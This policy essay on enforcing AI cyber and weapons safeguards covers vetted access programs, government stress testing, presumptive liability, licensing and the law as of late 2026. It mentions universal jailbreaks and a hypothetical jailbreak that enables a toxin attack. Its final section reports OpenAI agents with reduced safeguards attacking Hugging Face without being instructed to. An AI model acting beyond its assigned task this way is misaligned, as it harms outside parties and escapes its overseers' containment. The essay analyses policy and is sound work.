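Developers have responded by blocking most such help on their general models and unlocking it for people they have vetted. OpenAI launched one such program in February (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026) and its Daybreak program for security professionals in May. In October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security teams (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). It says its general models have "conservative cyber safeguards that block most cyber work".

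Anthropic requires all applicants to its program, even enterprise customers, to identify themselves and their organization, describe their security work and attest to the security controls that their chosen level requires. Individuals, including independent researchers and bug bounty hunters, can apply only for the level called Defense. Cycode, a software security company that joined the program, lists writing ransomware and stealing data in bulk among the uses that stay blocked for everyone, even after approval. These rules are stricter than what Hendrycks and colleagues suggested, which was to keep safeguards for new anonymous accounts and allow their removal for enterprise customers.

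OpenAI has published results from its own test of advanced cybersecurity requests, which show how much difference the levels make. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026) gives the results from August. The general version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of the requests. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI calls the starting point for most defenders, completed 2 percent. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model behind the higher level, Daybreak Red, completed 95 percent.

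For advanced work, joining the program makes almost no difference until a user reaches the top level. Blue users can scan their own code, check that a patch works and analyze malicious files, which is much of what an ordinary software team needs. They can't get help finding out whether a new flaw is exploitable, which an engineer would want to know when deciding which of 50 flaws to repair first. Even GPT-5.6-Cyber won't look for weak points in systems that are in live use. A utility would presumably need a test copy of its controls, and small utilities may not have one.

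Vetting has other drawbacks. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the blogger Graham Helton describes being blocked by Claude and then approved a few days after applying. Such a delay is a mild nuisance in planned research but a serious problem during an attack. An earlier version of Anthropic's program also required customers to let the company retain their data, which is awkward for a security firm that has promised its clients confidentiality. Anthropic acknowledged in June that many users found Fable's safeguards overly broad.

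Know-your-customer checks establish who someone is, but not what they will do. A vetted employee can turn to crime, and an attacker can steal a vetted account. OpenAI announced in August that Daybreak users would have to log in with hardware security keys, physical devices that a remote thief can't copy, and that it would add monitoring for unauthorized activity. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which introduced a successor model in November, says the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This seems a more promising way to separate legitimate use from misuse than judging the subject of a request, because what makes a break-in a crime is usually the lack of the owner's permission. The model still needs a way to verify that the permission is genuine. OpenAI is also limiting access to a small number of approved customers at first, according to Shao (2026), in *OpenAI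 debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*.

The companies have differed over how many defenders should get access. In its April 2026 action plan, OpenAI argued for giving vetted defenders wide access rather than limiting it to a small approved group, TechInformed reported. Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says* contrasted this with Anthropic's tighter approach, although Anthropic has since widened its program. OpenAI's head of national security policy, Sasha Baker, pointed out that attackers don't need the most advanced models and can do real harm with mid-tier ones. That is a good reason to admit more defenders, but it also means that restricting the top models leaves much ordinary cybercrime untouched.

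Some of these programs already work much as Toner recommends. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving its most capable model to a small group of organizations that secure critical software. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* says this gave those organizations "a window of time" to fix flaws before similar models reached malicious actors. Anthropic created this adaptation buffer by restricting access, so in this case the method in "Superintelligence Strategy" served Toner's purpose.

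The buffer helps infrastructure only if operators can use it to make repairs. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion in September 2026 to subsidized access, training, technical support and partnerships for essential services. Much of that may pay for the use of OpenAI's own products. AI can also find flaws faster than an understaffed utility can fix them. An operator that can't stop its pumps to install an update gains little from a longer list of flaws, and may need new equipment more than a better model.

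## How the safeguards would be enforced

Strong safeguards cost a developer money and annoy some of its customers, while most victims of an attack would never have dealt with the company. The developer therefore has reason to spend less on safeguards than the public would want. Hendrycks and colleagues propose two legal instruments to change this. Governments would run stress tests to look for weaknesses before an attack, and presumptive liability would make the developer bear part of the cost after one. "Superintelligence Strategy" gives each a single paragraph, so lawmakers would have to settle most of the details.

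### Stress testing

Government testers would check whether a system could help a non-expert make a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, or make the work much easier for an expert. Hendrycks and colleagues want officials involved because much of what governments know about weapons of mass destruction is classified. A company's own testers may not know which step usually stops non-experts, so they can't tell whether a model's answer would get someone past it. This reason is weaker for cyber weapons, since private companies employ many of the best hackers and publish much of what they learn.

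"Superintelligence Strategy" doesn't specify which systems need testing, or whether a company that adapts someone else's open-weight model counts as the developer. California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Officials can check these figures easily, but such thresholds would miss a small developer with a dangerous model, and the computing power needed for any given ability keeps falling. A threshold based on ability would suit the paper's purpose better, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the testing requirement applied to it.

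The pass mark is harder to set. AISI has found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, so a rule that a model passes only if nobody breaks it would fail them all. A workable standard would have to specify how much effort a model must withstand, such as 100 hours of work by a skilled team. Even if *n* independent attempts all fail, testers can be 95 percent confident only that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 failures, the rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent.

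Testers would also need a baseline. If officials passed a chatbot because it gave no more help than freely downloadable models, the standard would weaken each time those models improved.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that testing "ensures that AI developers address safeguard vulnerabilities", but testing only finds them. Since officials couldn't delay a release, the pressure to fix vulnerabilities would have to come from lawsuits or publicity. Publicity would be difficult because a full account of how a model helped with a nerve agent would itself be dangerous, and parts of it would probably be classified.

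OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is a blueprint for federal law that resembles the paper's scheme and fills in some of its gaps. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, would evaluate the most capable models and their safeguards before release and recommend fixes. The developer would still decide whether to release, but would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Models would therefore go untested if CAISI were understaffed, an arrangement that would suit OpenAI, since the law would regulate it.

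### Presumptive liability

In an American negligence case, the injured person must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Strict liability, which the paper cites for nuclear plants, removes the need to prove carelessness. Presumptive liability puts the burden of proof on the developer. This would help victims a good deal, because the developer holds the evidence, including usage logs, test results and internal messages about known jailbreaks.

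The paper doesn't say what would overturn the presumption. If passing the government's test were a complete defense, a developer would have no legal reason to improve its safeguards afterwards, although Hendrycks and colleagues want liability to encourage continual improvement. If passing had no legal weight, even a careful developer couldn't predict what it might owe. A court could instead treat a pass as evidence of care, alongside how quickly the developer fixed jailbreaks discovered later. But courts develop such rules by deciding cases, and they may decide very few about AI-assisted weapons before a catastrophic attack.

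Victims would still have to show that the attackers used this developer's system and that its help made a difference. Attackers may have consulted several models, including one run on their own computer that left no records with any company.

Liability also gives a developer less incentive to prevent harm when the damage exceeds what it can pay. Suppose a developer could pay at most $50 billion, a pandemic would do $1 trillion of harm, and a new safeguard would lower the yearly chance of such a pandemic from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. The safeguard would be worth 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year, to society, but would save the developer only 0.001 × $50 billion, or $50 million a year, in expected damages. A developer guided by liability alone would therefore refuse to spend $100 million a year on it. Holding the developer responsible for only a tenth of the harm would not change this, because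 $100 billion is still more than it could pay.

American nuclear law handles this problem with insurance. The Price-Anderson Act requires reactor operators to carry about $500 million in private insurance for each site and to pay into a shared pool if an accident costs more, which makes roughly $16 billion available in total. The paper's passage on liability proposes neither compulsory insurance nor a shared fund. Reactor operators also need licenses, so the nuclear industry is a precedent for combining liability with licensing rather than choosing between them.

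### The argument over licensing

Hendrycks and colleagues argue against licensing because best practices for safeguards can change every year and most government agencies lack the expertise to identify new ones. These are good reasons not to make a license require a particular filter or circuit breaker, but they are much weaker against a license that depends on results. A regulator could refuse to approve any model whose safeguards its testers broke within 100 hours, whatever methods the developer had used, and the paper already recommends that officials run that kind of test.

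Officials who are competent enough to run the stress test also know enough to act on the result, and a test run by less competent officials is worth little. Breaking a safeguard takes less knowledge than designing a good one, and governments do have weapons experts. The paper could cite both facts in defense of testing, but they support licensing by results just as much. Courts also have less technical expertise than agencies, and under the liability rule a jury might have to decide in 2031 whether a filter from 2027 had been good enough.

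AISI shows that a government can build a capable testing team, but a government can also lose one. A Federal News Network commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), argued that the United States needs to start rebuilding its expertise now.

A stronger argument against licensing is that an agency with the power to block a model can block it by mistake, for political reasons, or because it has too few staff to finish the review. The order that took two of Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 showed how damaging a hasty decision can be. But the government issued that order without a licensing statute, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes approval before release as, in effect, the Trump administration's current approach. A law with published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal might therefore restrain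 officials more than the present arrangement does.

Some of those closest to the debate now ask for more than the paper proposed. In June, Anthropic called for governments to have authority to block risky models, according to Constantin (2026). In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), the signers asked for binding government standards and compulsory independent audits. They included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an affiliate of the center that Hendrycks directs.

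### Hazard levels, company frameworks, audits and voluntary tests

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned proposal that circulated in November 2026, would have the government prescribe safeguards according to how dangerous a model is. Standards officials, the national laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires. The scale would be modeled on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models and facilities, and check safeguards while developers were still building them.

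The best argument for hazard levels is that the other instruments depend on them. Examiners can't enforce requirements that nobody has written, and courts can't easily judge liability without knowing what a developer should have done. A published level would largely settle what a developer has to show to overturn a presumption of responsibility. But models are harder to classify than nuclear facilities, whose category depends mainly on how much radioactive material they hold, which inspectors can measure. A model's hazard depends on what users can get it to do, and new tools or prompting methods can change that after release. The proposal's liability section covers only AI for high-risk military and intelligence work, so it would not apply to a public chatbot.

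Under company frameworks, each developer decides which abilities are dangerous, which safeguards those abilities require, and what to publish about both. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve such frameworks. Companies can act quickly under this system because they know their own systems best and can revise their policies without waiting for a legislature. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, had reached version 3.1 by April. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), adds that requiring disclosure first gives governments evidence for better rules later, whereas setting rules too early could entrench ones that don't work.

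The drawback is that the company sets its own standard. The evaluation nonprofit METR (2025) published a sample framework based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice and partly on SB 53, but warned that it did not believe the sample reduced risks to acceptable levels. A developer could probably satisfy much of a disclosure law with a similar document.

Independent audits address a different weakness. According to Brundage and colleagues (2026), outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate. An auditor can read confidential records and report on them without making them public. But an audit that compares a company's conduct with its own framework shows only whether the company kept its promises, not whether those promises were adequate. A private auditor may also lack the classified knowledge that "Superintelligence Strategy" considers essential.

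Voluntary testing agreements need no legislation, and officials can change the tests as soon as attackers change their methods. Companies may also share more with testers who can't punish them. But the public may never learn what the tests cover. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing models in August 2026 and had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the lack of legal powers to access models among the gaps in UK policy. AISI has produced some of the best public evidence on safeguards, but it depends on developers for access to their models.

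### The law in December 2026

No American law yet both requires government testing and imposes liability for misuse. The dates and reporting deadlines for the state laws in this table come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), and the Illinois audit rule comes from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026).

| | Status | Safeguards | Testing | Disclosure | Liability |
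|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The paper's proposal | Not law | Developer chooses | Compulsory, by government | Not specified | Presumed partial responsibility for grave misuse |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developer chooses, then must follow its own framework | No government test | Framework; incidents within 15 days | Fines up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Developer chooses | No government test | Framework; incidents within 72 hours | Fines up to $1 million for a first violation |
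| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Developer chooses | Annual independent audit from 2028 | Similar to New York | No presumption for misuse |
| EU AI Act | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Developer must reduce severe risks by methods it chooses | Compulsory, by developer; European Commission may also test | Records and serious incidents, to regulators | Fines up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
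| US federal government | No statute | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Ordinary law |

The EU AI Act goes further than the paper in letting the European Commission itself evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. These models face the Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses such a risk. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to assess and reduce risks including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI notes that American companies have signed.

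Neither the Act nor the Code compensates victims, but the EU's revised Product Liability Directive might. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to apply it. The directive treats software as a product and requires manufacturers to pay for injuries caused by a defect, even if someone else's act contributed. Courts have yet to decide whether a chatbot that has been jailbroken counts as defective.

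In the United States, federal policy rests on an executive order and company commitments. The order came out on June 1, a day before OpenAI's blueprint, according to Khan's (2026) commentary on the blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have since agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by December 31 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

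Congress is considering several stricter proposals. In September, senators discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell proposed mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

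Hashim and colleagues compare three newer bills, all of which would let the government block dangerous models while leaving stronger state laws in place. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent evaluators and set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government standards, though most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

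The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. That describes an AI agent that goes astray, but may not cover a chatbot that does what a terrorist asks. A House Democrat's October draft, reported in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, may be closer to the paper's idea because it would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Congress has so far shown more interest in the power to block models, which the paper tried to do without, than in presumptive liability for misuse.

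The Democrats won both chambers in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues expect that states may act sooner than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### A model that passes its tests and is then misused

Suppose government testers spend 200 hours on a new public chatbot and fail to get useful help with a biological weapon. Eight months after release, a small group finds a new jailbreak, gets detailed advice on making a toxin, and uses the toxin to kill 20 people and seriously injure 60. The damages come to $2 billion.

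Under the paper's scheme, the victims would sue and show that the group had relied on the chatbot. The court would presume that the developer was partly responsible, and the developer would cite its passing test result in response. If the court accepted the pass as a full defense, the victims would get nothing from the developer. If it treated the pass as one piece of evidence and put the developer's share of responsibility at 20 percent, the developer would owe $400 million. The testers' report might be the most important document in the case, but the government could withhold the classified parts.

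Under SB 53, the developer would have to report the incident to California's emergency services office. The state's attorney general could then seek a penalty if the company had broken its own published framework. If the company had followed the framework, it would owe no penalty under SB 53, even if the framework was weak. The victims would have to prove carelessness themselves in an ordinary negligence case. If the attackers had used the chatbot to hack a water utility instead, the event might not count as catastrophic under SB 53. The law's definition covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

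If the company also offered the chatbot in Europe, the EU AI Act would require it to report the incident, and the Commission could test the model and order it off the market. Passing an American test would not prove that the company had met its European duties. If it had neglected them, it could be fined far more than SB 53 allows, but the money would not go to the victims.

### California's suit against OpenAI

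On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over an attack that its AI agents carried out in July on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). A government can therefore at least bring such a claim without a law on presumptive liability, though no court has yet ruled on whether the claim is sound.

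The case differs from the paper's scenario. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the agents were in an internal cybersecurity evaluation, nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and the company had reduced their safeguards to test their full abilities. The case is therefore mostly about whether OpenAI contained its agents properly, and a ruling against the company would do little to clarify how well a filter has to resist a determined customer.

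There was also no malicious customer to share the blame. After a terrorist attack, a developer would argue that the terrorist's crime, not the developer's carelessness, caused the harm. American courts sometimes accept that argument, especially if the defendant couldn't have foreseen the crime. The argument is much harder for OpenAI to make when its own agents carried out the attack. A win for California could still help victims of misuse if the court held that developers owe a duty of care to outsiders, because those victims would have to establish the same duty.

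Stress testers who want to know what an attacker would gain by getting past the safeguards have to reduce them, as OpenAI did in this incident, or switch them off. A government laboratory that did this with a capable hacking model would have to contain the model better than OpenAI did.
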